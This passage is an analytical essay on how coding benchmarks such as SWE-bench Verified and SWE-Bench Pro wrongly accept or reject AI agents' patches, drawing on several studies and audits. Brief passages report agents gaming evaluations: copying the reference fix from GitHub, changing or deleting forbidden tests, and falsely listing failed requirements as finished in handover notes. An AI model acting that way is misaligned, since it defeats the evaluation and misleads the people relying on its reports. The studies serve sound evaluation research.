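SymPy can leave a formula unevaluated, so that `1 + 1` is not simplified to 2. In the issue behind the task sympy-22714, a user turned evaluation off and tried to create the point (1, 2). SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates, although neither coordinate was imaginary.

The error came from a safety check. For each coordinate `a`, SymPy computes the imaginary part, `im(a)`, and raises the error if Python counts the result as true. Normally `im(1)` is 0, which counts as false. With evaluation off, SymPy keeps `im(1)` as an unevaluated formula, and Python counts that as true. In outline, the two patches change the check like this:

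```
Original code:
    if im(a) counts as true for any coordinate a:
        raise the error

Developers' patch:
    if im(a) is known to differ from zero for any coordinate a:
        raise the error

CodeStory's patch:
    if evaluation is on:
        if im(a) counts as true for any coordinate a:
            raise the error
```

Both patches let the user create the point (1, 2), and both pass SWE-bench's tests. The test from PatchDiff calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the imaginary unit. The developers' version correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's version creates the invalid point because it skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The original code would have rejected this point, so CodeStory's patch fixes the reported bug but introduces a new one.

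### How many patches diverged, and why

PatchDiff found tests on which 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from their reference patches. The rate was between 27% and 32% for each of the three systems. Of these patches, 215 had passed the developers' full test suite. PatchDiff missed another 23 patches that failed that suite, so 283 patches (32%) differed from their reference patches on at least one tested input.

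That leaves 594 patches with no known difference, though some of them may still behave differently from the developers' patches. The developers' tests had already exposed 68 divergent patches, and PatchDiff flagged only 45 of these. If it also missed a third of all divergent patches, the true number would be about 390, or 45% of the total. This is only a rough guess, because the differences that developers' tests expose may be easier or harder to find than others. Some patches are certainly equivalent, because 15 of the 133 in the comparison with the test generators had the same code as the reference patch.

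To find out where the differences came from, Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 77 of the 260 divergent patches by hand.

| Source of the difference | Patches |
|---|---|
| Both patches make the same change but implement it differently | 36 (46.8%) |
| The agent's patch changes something that the reference patch leaves alone | 21 (27.3%) |
| The two patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) |
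| The agent's patch lacks a change that the reference patch makes | 4 (5.2%) |

The differences in behavior came from something the agent added about five times as often as from something it left out. Of the 21 additions, 13 handled an extra situation, such as a special input, and eight changed the program's logic. An extra check can make a program more robust, but it can also break things that worked.

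### Different behaviour is not always wrong behaviour

The researchers then judged each of the 77 patches against its issue. They called a patch correct if it did what the issue asked and introduced no errors.

They judged 22 patches (28.6%) certainly incorrect. Eleven of these fixed the issue but broke something else, as in sympy-22714, and six fixed it for only some valid inputs. Three contained a harmful change unrelated to the issue. In the django-15104 patch, for example, the agent fixed the bug but also repeated a line of code, which put duplicate entries in a list. The last two contained plain coding mistakes, such as a reference to an error type that the file never defines. Faulty additions account for eight of the 22.

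Only four patches (5.2%) were certainly correct. Two of them behaved differently from the developers' patches because the developers had also made a change irrelevant to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

For the remaining 51 patches (66.2%), the researchers could not tell which behaviour was right. In matplotlib-25311, for example, a user of the charting library Matplotlib could not save a figure to a file because Python could not save the figure's *canvas*, the object that displays it. CodeStory's patch and the developers' patch both leave the canvas out of the file, but only the developers' patch makes it available again after loading. The issue doesn't specify whether a loaded figure needs its canvas. OpenAI's reviewers had kept only tasks with reasonably clear descriptions, but those descriptions still leave many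 details open.

### From 77 patches to an inflated score

The estimate for all 877 patches assumes that incorrect patches are as common among the 260 divergent ones as in the sample. It then adds the 23 patches that failed the developers' tests without PatchDiff noticing:

(22/77 × 260 + 23) / 877 ≈ 97 / 877 ≈ 11%

The three systems made 500 attempts each, so 97 wrongly accepted patches out of 1,500 would raise their average score by about 6.5 points. The main text of Wang and colleagues' study gives 11.0% and 6.4 points, while its abstract and the version supplied for the conference programme give 6.2 points, a discrepancy too small to matter.

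The undecided patches affect the 11.0% estimate much more than sampling error does. The researchers put the margin of error from sampling at 9.4 percentage points, which would place the share of incorrect patches between about 8% and 14%. But the estimate counts all 51 undecided patches as correct. If they were all wrong, the same formula would give 31%. The true figure is presumably between 11.0% and 31%, and it could be higher still if PatchDiff missed many differences. The 11.0% is therefore best read as a cautious estimate of the share of patches that are demonstrably wrong.

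### SWE-bench+ and UTBoost

An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), found a higher rate by reading patches. It compared 251 passing patches from a GPT-4-based agent with the developers' patches and attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests: 32 patches were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and nine edited different files or functions than the developers did. On the Verified tasks, 25 of 112 passing patches (22%) were incorrect or incomplete. Judgements made by reading patches are weaker evidence than a failing test, and an edit in an unexpected place can still be a valid fix. The study also found that for about a third of the passing patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which makes a task easier but doesn't make the resulting patch wrong.

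*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds tests to the benchmark, so they can also check later submissions. The researchers gave GPT-4o the issue, the existing tests and an outline of the project. The model picked the three files most likely to need new tests, then the relevant functions or classes, then the lines, and finally wrote the tests using the code around those lines. The researchers sampled 61 answers per task, most with settings that make the model's output more varied. They ran the new tests on both the submitted patch and the developers' patch, and two researchers inspected every case in which the results differed.

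In the task seaborn-3010, the function `PolyFit` fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asks for it to handle missing data. The developers' test removes x and y from the same rows, while the new test has seven rows and removes only one x value. The reference patch drops the whole row, but a patch from an IBM agent removes missing values from each column separately, which leaves six x values and seven y values and causes an error.

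UTBoost's tests exposed 92 wrongly passed patches on SWE-bench Verified and 170 on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes. The researchers also found faults in the script that reads the test results. In one Django task, the log split a test's result over two lines, and the script read the description on the second line as the test's name. Correcting such faults exposed 79 wrongly passed patches on Verified and 64 on Lite. Some patches were caught both ways, so the totals were 169 for Verified and 176 for Lite. Nearly half the errors on Verified came from misread results, which stronger tests alone would not have fixed.

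These corrections changed 24.4% of the ranks on the Verified leaderboard (11 of 45) and 40.9% on Lite (18 of 44). The scores changed little. Amazon's agent, first on Verified, dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the runner-up. UTBoost found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 Verified tasks, but it could check only tasks that at least one agent had already solved, and later tools found many more tasks with weak tests.

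### Stronger tests for newer agents

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. GPT-5 first wrote tests for lines of code connected to the fix. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the reference patch and added tests to catch any that still passed. Of the agents' patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

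Some rejected patches may be correct. The researchers found 53 tasks with new tests that required incidental details of the reference patch, and they rewrote or removed those tests. Excluding all 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683 (15.2%). The researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, most often faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35), but they reported no category for valid alternatives to the reference patch.

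Their leading example is debatable. In django-10973, Django has to pass a database password to another program through an *environment variable*, a named setting that can hold only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches do not, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. According to the researchers' summary, the issue is a request for Django to use the environment variable and does not mention numeric passwords. Wang and colleagues might well have classified these patches as undecided.

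Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a more cautious estimate in *Probe to Generate*. They made small changes to the reference patches and found that for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%), at least one altered version still passed SWE-bench's tests. They then had GPT-5 mini write tests that these versions would fail, and kept 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. The ten highest-ranked agents with public patches had roughly 3,850 passing patches in total, and 329 of these (8.5%) failed the new tests. Individual agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

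One rejected patch, written by the agent Trae, was for django-11276. Django's function `escape` replaces special characters with codes so that text is safe to display on a web page, and the issue asked for a change to one of these codes. Another function, `urlize`, turns web addresses into links and has to convert the codes back. Trae updated only `escape`. The developers' test checks only `escape`, while the new test runs both functions and checks the resulting link.

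Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the 329 rejected patches and judged all of them invalid, though they mention one ambiguous case elsewhere in the paper. This makes their 8.5% a better guide to wrong patches than the 19.8% from SWE-ABS, although their tests may miss more errors. When they reran UTBoost on the same agents, it rejected 129 patches, but their own tests had rejected only 14 of those. With so little overlap, both sets of tests must have missed many divergent patches.

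### Has the rate fallen?

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in these studies, on all 500 Verified tasks. Opus 4.8 passed 425 of them (85.0%). A language model acting as an auditor then tried to write a test for each passing patch that the agent's code would fail and the developers' code would pass. The auditor succeeded for 134 patches, which left 291, or 58.2% of all tasks, without such a test. The paper describes the loss as 26.8% of passing patches, but 134 is 26.8% of all 500 tasks and 31.5% of the 425 passing patches.

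| Study | Passing patches examined | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 112, GPT-4 | Incorrect or incomplete on reading | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, three systems | Any difference that PatchDiff found | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, three systems | Estimated to be incorrect | 11.0% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, top 30 agents | Failed the added tests | 19.8% |
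| Li and colleagues | About 3,850, top 10 agents | Failed the added tests | 8.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425, Claude Opus 4.8 | Any difference that the auditor found | 31.5% |

The right comparison for the Claude Opus 4.8 figure is PatchDiff's 29.6%, not the 11.0%, because the 29.6% also counts differences whether or not they are errors. Li and colleagues mistakenly cite it as the share of incorrect patches. The comparison shows no fall in divergence. But the auditor used a much better model than PatchDiff did, so it may have found more of the differences. Claude Opus 4.8 also passed many tasks that the earlier systems had failed, and if those tasks are harder, their fixes probably leave more room for divergence.

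Comparing agents on the same tests is fairer. In Li and colleagues' results, the two agents that used Claude Opus 4.5 each lost 21 of 396 passing patches (5.3%), while the weaker agent TRAE lost 45 of 376 (12.0%). Better agents seem to leave fewer of these faults, but contamination could produce the same pattern, since patches recalled from training data behave like the originals.

### What model-written tests and reference patches can settle

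All of these studies except *SWE-Bench+* depend on tests written by language models, which are often unreliable. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how reliable such tests are, using 82,579 agent patches for 619 tasks from other benchmarks. A good set of tests should accept the patches that pass a benchmark's official tests and reject those that fail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers judge patches, reports the best results. The model's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it for 59.3% of tasks, but they also sorted every sampled patch correctly for only 9.2%. This standard is strict, since one misjudged patch is enough to fail a task, and the official verdicts are sometimes wrong. Still, a test that the reference patch passes may reject other correct patches.

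To guard against this, Li and colleagues rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discarded any new test that then failed. This and a check by a language model removed 23% of their candidate tests. Ma and colleagues relied on the auditor's tests without having people judge the 134 differences, so nobody knows how many were errors.

The reference patch can also be the wrong one. In sympy-23262, SymPy generated Python code that left out the comma required in a one-element tuple, such as `(1,)`. The developers' patch puts a comma at the end of every tuple, so an empty tuple becomes `(,)`, which is not valid Python. The patch from the agent Learn-by-interact adds the comma only where Python needs it, so it produces the correct `()`. Wang and colleagues use this pair as an example of divergent implementations. A method that keeps only tests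 the reference patch passes could not expose the developers' mistake.

Human judgement also leaves some uncertainty about whether patches behave like the developers' patches. In an older experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers per patch, and all five agreed on only 118. In the PatchDiff study, one researcher made the judgements and consulted a second only on doubtful cases.

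Better task descriptions would remove some of the doubt. Ma and colleagues repeated their experiment with a precise description of the required behaviour, written by a model with access to the developers' patch. Claude Opus 4.8 then passed 97.8% of the tasks, and the auditor found a difference in 18% of the passing patches, down from 31.5%. This suggests that many differences arise because the agent has to guess what the developers wanted. In another version, the agent received a formal specification and had to supply code with a machine-checked proof that the code met it. It succeeded on about 94% of tasks. But a specification that didn't mention the canvas of a loaded Matplotlib figure would leave that question open, as the original issue did, and Matplotlib's maintainers are best placed to answer it.

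## Would maintainers accept the passing patches?

In a study that METR published in March 2026, four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by AI agents as if they were ordinary pull requests, and decided which they would merge. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, a tool for running Python tests. Their standard differs from functional equivalence, because a maintainer can reject a patch that behaves exactly like the developers' own and accept one that behaves differently.

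### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They covered 95 of the 500 Verified tasks. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the other 31 served only to check those tests.

METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project as it stood before the fix, so the maintainers could review it on GitHub as usual. They accepted the patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how much progress it made towards a mergeable patch. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

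Some of the conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the maintainers had to review the patches without continuous integration, the automatic checks that many projects run on every pull request. Instead, METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

In a smaller comparison in August 2025, METR (2025) had its own staff review one model's patches for 18 tasks. The reference patches for those tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample.

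### The developers' own patches as a baseline

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection does not always mean that a patch is bad. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 reference patches that the projects had already merged with the agents' patches. The four maintainers would have merged only 32 of the 47 reference patches (68%). They rated about 85% of the reference patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones were close to acceptable.

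METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning it did half as well as the developers. The test results need no adjustment because every reference patch passes the tests.

On average, the models scored 34.9 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than on SWE-bench's tests, or 24.2 points lower after the adjustment. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and wrote a mergeable patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The maintainers would thus have merged about 40% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the developers' patches. LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that the maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model. After the adjustment, about 42% of the passing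 patches would still be rejected, which METR describes as roughly half.

The baseline is the least certain part of this calculation because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's margins of error exclude this uncertainty. The adjusted gap could therefore be as small as 16 points or as large as 30.

METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks, because METR didn't choose the 31 patches at random and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 19%.

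The gap looks larger when METR converts the scores into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is 50 minutes based on the test results and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5's falls from 39 minutes to 2. These estimates are rough because nearly all the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short.

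### Which rejections concern behaviour

The maintainers chose between three main reasons for a rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or it contains bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- **Code quality:** the code is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Of the reasons for rejecting a patch, only faulty core functionality and damage to other code concern what the program does. A rejection for either reason is evidence that the patch is not equivalent to the developers' patch, unless the developers' patch has the same fault. A rejection for code quality provides almost no evidence about equivalence.

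Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that failed at core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

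METR's "roughly half" therefore doesn't estimate how many passing patches misbehave. The PatchDiff study's 11% is closer to that. When maintainers rejected a patch on functional grounds, their judgment was weaker evidence than a failing test, because they had no test results of their own to go on. But they know what their project is supposed to do, so they can often settle the kind of case that Wang and colleagues had to leave undecided.

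### Equivalent but unmergeable, mergeable but different

Suppose a public library wants to show late fees on its website, in its emails and on its receipts. An agent copies the rule `days > 30` into three files, where a careful developer would have called `late_fee` in each. The two versions are functionally equivalent because they show every borrower the same fee. But if the library later shortens the limit to 14 days, somebody has to find and change all three copies. Maintainers also have to consider how easy code will be to change, which functional equivalence doesn't cover.

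In METR's baseline, maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 reference patches. Since a reference patch is equivalent to itself, this shows that maintainers sometimes reject patches that are equivalent to the reference.

An agent's patch can also avoid a bug in the developers' own fix, as one did with empty tuples in sympy-23262. Nobody asked SymPy's maintainers about that patch, but they would have little reason to prefer the version with the bug.

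| | Maintainers would merge it | Maintainers would not merge it |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaves like the developers' patch** | 32 of the 47 reference patches | 15 of the 47 reference patches |
| **Behaves differently** | Probably the agent's patch for sympy-23262 | Probably the sympy-22714 patch, which allows invalid points |

### Limits of the study and replies to it

METR says the agents might do much better with different instructions or a chance to revise. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets a reviewer's comments and tries again. Many of the problems the maintainers found, such as departures from the project's style, are easy to fix once someone points them out.

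The models in the study are also old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and scores on SWE-bench Verified have risen considerably since then. The study doesn't show how many of the newer models' patches maintainers would merge.

Three projects and four reviewers are also a small sample. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, some of the variation may reflect how strict those two people were. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the reference patches, which were already part of their projects. They saw the same issue several times with different patches, but METR found that they became neither stricter nor more lenient as they went on.

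The Decoder wrote that the study raises serious questions about the benchmark's validity. METR was milder, concluding that benchmarks are still informative and can be used to compare models, but that a 60% score does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues.

METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but called the evidence weak. When it kept only the models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. Another reply, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, looks at the merge rates alone and disputes that they rise steadily. With five models, the data cannot settle the matter. The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions does not depend on the outcome of this dispute.

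### Senior SWE-Bench adds a score for taste

METR's method requires paid maintainers for every new model, so a benchmark has to automate a similar standard to apply it routinely. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* does this for 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, with instructions written like a message from a colleague. In one task, the agent has to find out why a service has stopped confirming to its database which changes it has processed, so that a backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the service.

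Snorkel AI puts each patch through six checks:

- **Verifiers:** the patch passes behavioural tests written in advance.
- **Validation:** for new features, a second agent writes more behavioural tests to suit the submitted patch, following an expert's recipe, and the patch passes them.
- **Rubric:** the patch scores above 0.5 on a list of criteria for the task.
- **Bloat:** the patch stays under a limit of 2×, presumably twice the size of the reference patch.
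- **Codebase practice:** the patch scores more than 2 out of 5 for its fit with the project's conventions.
- **Relative taste:** the patch scores more than 2 out of 5 for quality in comparison with an expert's solution.

The *basic solve rate* is the share of runs that pass the verifiers and the validation. The *tasteful solve rate* is the share that pass all six checks. Unlike fixed tests, the validation agent can adapt to whatever names the submitted code uses. Snorkel AI first runs the agent on the reference patch three times, and drops the task unless the patch passes every time.

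| Model | Results from | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | early July 2026 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | early July 2026 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | November 2026 | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | November 2026 | 53.7% | 34.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 60.0% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 61.8% | 39.3% |

In the early results, reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026), GPT-5.5 wrote working code more often than Claude Fable 5, but little more than a quarter of GPT-5.5's working patches were also tasteful, compared with more than 60% of Fable 5's. METR's maintainers had seen a similar weakness in GPT-5. In the November results, more than a third of Claude Opus 5.5's working patches still fail on taste.

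The tasteful rate is less stable than the basic rate. By the end of July, GPT-5.5's tasteful rate had nearly doubled, from 14 of 88 tasks to 28 of 95. In *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion (2026)*, Ehrenberg describes two changes made in between: three runs per model instead of one, and a panel of two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose scores are averaged. The panel lowered scores by about 4% on average, so it doesn't explain the rise. The added tasks don't explain it either, because at most 12 of the 95 were new, and solving all 12 tastefully would have brought GPT-5.5 only to 26. Chance probably played a part, and tasteful rates from different versions of the leaderboard should not be compared.

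The benchmark also left out 12 tasks in early July because at least one agent had successfully cheated on them. The most common way agents cheat is to look for the project's real fix, and a copy of that fix would probably count as tasteful too.

### SWE-Gate turns review comments into tests

Tests can check some of what reviewers demand. Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, received a pull request that added a new way to leave fields out of its output. The code worked, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public format that other programs relied on, and suggested adding a parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are left out, and another that programs written for the old format still run.

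*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds 303 tasks around requirements from code review, which it calls review constraints. A language model extracted each explicit request from the review comments on merged pull requests. The researchers discarded requests about naming, formatting or documentation, and any that were too vague to test. They kept a request only if it added a requirement missing from the issue and if a natural fix could work without meeting it.

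An agent then looked for a place in another project where the same constraint would make sense, and planted a bug there. It wrote a functional test for the bug, a separate test for the constraint, and two patches. Both patches had to pass the functional test, but only one could pass the constraint test. This guarantees that the constraint can be met and that fixing the bug does not automatically meet it. The researchers inspected all the finished tasks by hand.

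In one task, a function that exports data tables accepts data types it cannot handle. The fix requested in the issue is to raise an error, and the constraint is that the message must name the unsupported type. A patch whose error message reads only "unsupported type" fixes the bug but violates the constraint.

He and colleagues tested four models. When the agents received the constraint along with the issue, 644 of their patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34%) failed the constraint test. GPT-5.5 did best, violating the constraint in 67 of its 227 working patches. When the agents received only the issue, about 49% of working patches failed the constraint test. The 34% is the fairer figure because the constraint test is too strict when the agent has not seen the constraint. However, real contributors also face constraints they haven't seen when they submit a patch to an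 unfamiliar project.

GPT-5.4-mini fixed 71.6% of the bugs without the stated constraint and 61.7% with it, perhaps because the extra requirement made the work harder. Each model ran only once per task, so part of the drop may be chance.

Most of these constraints concern behaviour, and about half of the tasks involve errors and how the program reports them. The SWE-Gate failures therefore differ from METR's rejections for code quality. If obs includes error messages and compatibility with older programs, a patch that violates such a constraint is not equivalent to the reference patch. SWE-Gate cannot establish whether maintainers would insist on the constraint, because each one comes from a review in another project.

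### SWE-CoWork scatters the requirements among colleagues

The benchmarks above give the agent its task in writing. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) instead places agents in a simulated software company, where they have to find out most of the requirements themselves. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real repository. A language model plays the company's 26 employees, each of whom knows only part of what is needed.

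*Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German press report by Cornelißen (2026), describes the set-up. The agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours. On average, the requirements are spread over six colleagues, and the reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the fail-to-pass tests and completed 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. No other model completed more than one.

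Such a difference is less strange than it looks. If an assignment has k independent parts and an agent gets each one right with probability q, it completes the whole with probability

q^k

When q is 0.63, the completion rate is 10% with five parts and 6% with six, so a few separate requirements are enough to turn a fairly good test result into a very low completion rate.

A second experiment shows that the parts are not really independent, though. Xuan gave two models the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra's share of passing tests rose to nearly 79%, a rate at which the formula predicts it would complete about a quarter of the assignments. It still completed 8 assignments. The additional passes must have come mostly in assignments where something else remained wrong.

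Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right person, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. It also failed tests for requirements it had obtained: 56% of the failed tests that could be traced to a requirement concerned one that the agent already knew about.

If the tests are fair, a program that fails any of them is not equivalent to the reference, however many others it passes. The agent may also not tell maintainers about the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 listed 826 requirements as finished in its handover notes, and 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that explicitly forbade changes to existing tests.

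## SWE-Bench Pro and tests that reject valid solutions

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Many of the faults were the kind that Scale AI, the data company that released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, had worked hard to prevent.

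### How Scale AI built the benchmark

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects and divided them into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps them private for later checks |
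| Commercial | 276 | 18 projects bought from startups | The code is private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects all have *copyleft* licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on such code. But a licence is only a deterrent, and anyone can still copy the public fixes from GitHub. OpenAI warned in its announcement of GPT-5.5 that labs had seen signs of memorisation on the public tasks, as Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). The commercial part offers better protection. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 15.7% of it, compared with at least 25.9% of the public part, though business code may simply be harder.

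SWE-Bench Pro excludes trivial changes of up to 10 lines to keep its tasks difficult. Its average reference patch changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two changed lines. No project contributes more than 100 tasks, so none can dominate the score as Django does in Verified.

Each task comes from two consecutive commits, which are saved versions of a project, and the developers' explanation of the change was often too thin to work from. One commit message read "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and had no description. People therefore rewrote each task in up to three parts:

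- **Problem statement:** what is wrong or missing, in the style of a GitHub issue. For the vCard task, it explains that the program cannot import contacts in a newer file format and lists the steps to reproduce the failure.
- **Requirements:** the behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement states that message.
- **Interface:** the names, locations, inputs and outputs of any new functions or classes that the tests call.

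The interface is meant to prevent failures like pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified, where the tests call a function whose name the agent could not know. Reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. As in SWE-bench, an agent solves a task only if its patch passes every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test.

### From 23% to 99%

At release, GPT-5 led the public part with 23.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 23.1%, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site. Deng and colleagues report the same score for GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. At high effort, it scored 25.9% with a limit of $2 per task and 41.8% in a run for which they mention no limit, so the budget probably mattered a great deal.

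By spring 2026, OpenAI was reporting 57.7% for GPT-5.4. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 54.7% for the same model in OpenAI's scaffold and 50.5% in a terminal-only scaffold. The best score on the public part reached 80.3% eight months after the first results, and a corrected version of the benchmark raised it to 99.4% in October.

Some of the rise came from cheating. Agents could find the developers' fix in the project's version history or download it from GitHub. In one test, a leading model copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because of such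 copying.

### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In the first review, AI agents investigated each flagged task. They could read the project's code, run the tests, study how other attempts had failed, and check whether conventions in the surrounding code supplied details that seemed to be missing. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In total, 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, were judged broken in this review.

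In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task. They assessed each one from the problem statement, tests and reference patch before they could use the filter's analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's "about 30%" lies between the two results.

The audit sorted the faults into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the prompt doesn't mention.
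- **Underspecified prompts** omit behaviour that the tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a blog post from a company that sells its own evaluations, identifies overly strict tests as the most common fault. OpenAI reports that low-coverage tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. The two reviews agreed on the category in 74% of cases, so the total number of faulty tasks is more reliable than the breakdown by type of fault. The total may also be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

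Models can pass some broken tasks. The agent review flagged 200 tasks as broken, leaving 531 others. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Low-coverage tests could explain about 30 of these passes. For the rest, the model may have guessed what the developers wanted, remembered it, or copied the fix.

### One space or two

One of the broken tasks comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's online book catalogue. The agent has to write a method, `TocEntry.to_markdown()`, that turns an entry in a book's table of contents into a line of text. The statement specifies the format down to the individual space and gives examples. The hidden test expects something else. With a dot for each space before the first bar, the two versions are:

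```
Statement:      ·| Chapter 1 | 1       **·| Chapter 1 | 1
Hidden test:   ··| Chapter 1 | 1      **··| Chapter 1 | 1
```

An agent that follows the statement writes the stars, one space, a bar, the title, another bar and the page number. The developers' code probably leaves room for a label such as "1.2" before the first bar, so an entry without a label has two spaces there. Any program that ignores spaces around the bars would read the same entry from either line. But the test compares the lines character by character, so the agent fails even though it followed the statement.

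If obs is the exact text, the agent's code is not functionally equivalent to the developers' code, and the test correctly detects this. But it is a mistake to count the difference as a failure to solve the task, because code that satisfies the task statement here cannot also match the developers' code.

More often, the statement omits a requirement. In a task from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes, the agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the agent has to use the name of its folder instead. Two systems did so and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test requires `Sample`, because the developers' code removes the `.app` ending, a step the statement omits.

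### Why the errors need not cancel

Over-strict tests lower a score and weak tests raise it. Let T be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, a the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and b the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The score is then

score = T × (1 − a) + (1 − T) × b

Suppose a and b are both 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and three agents attempt 100 tasks.

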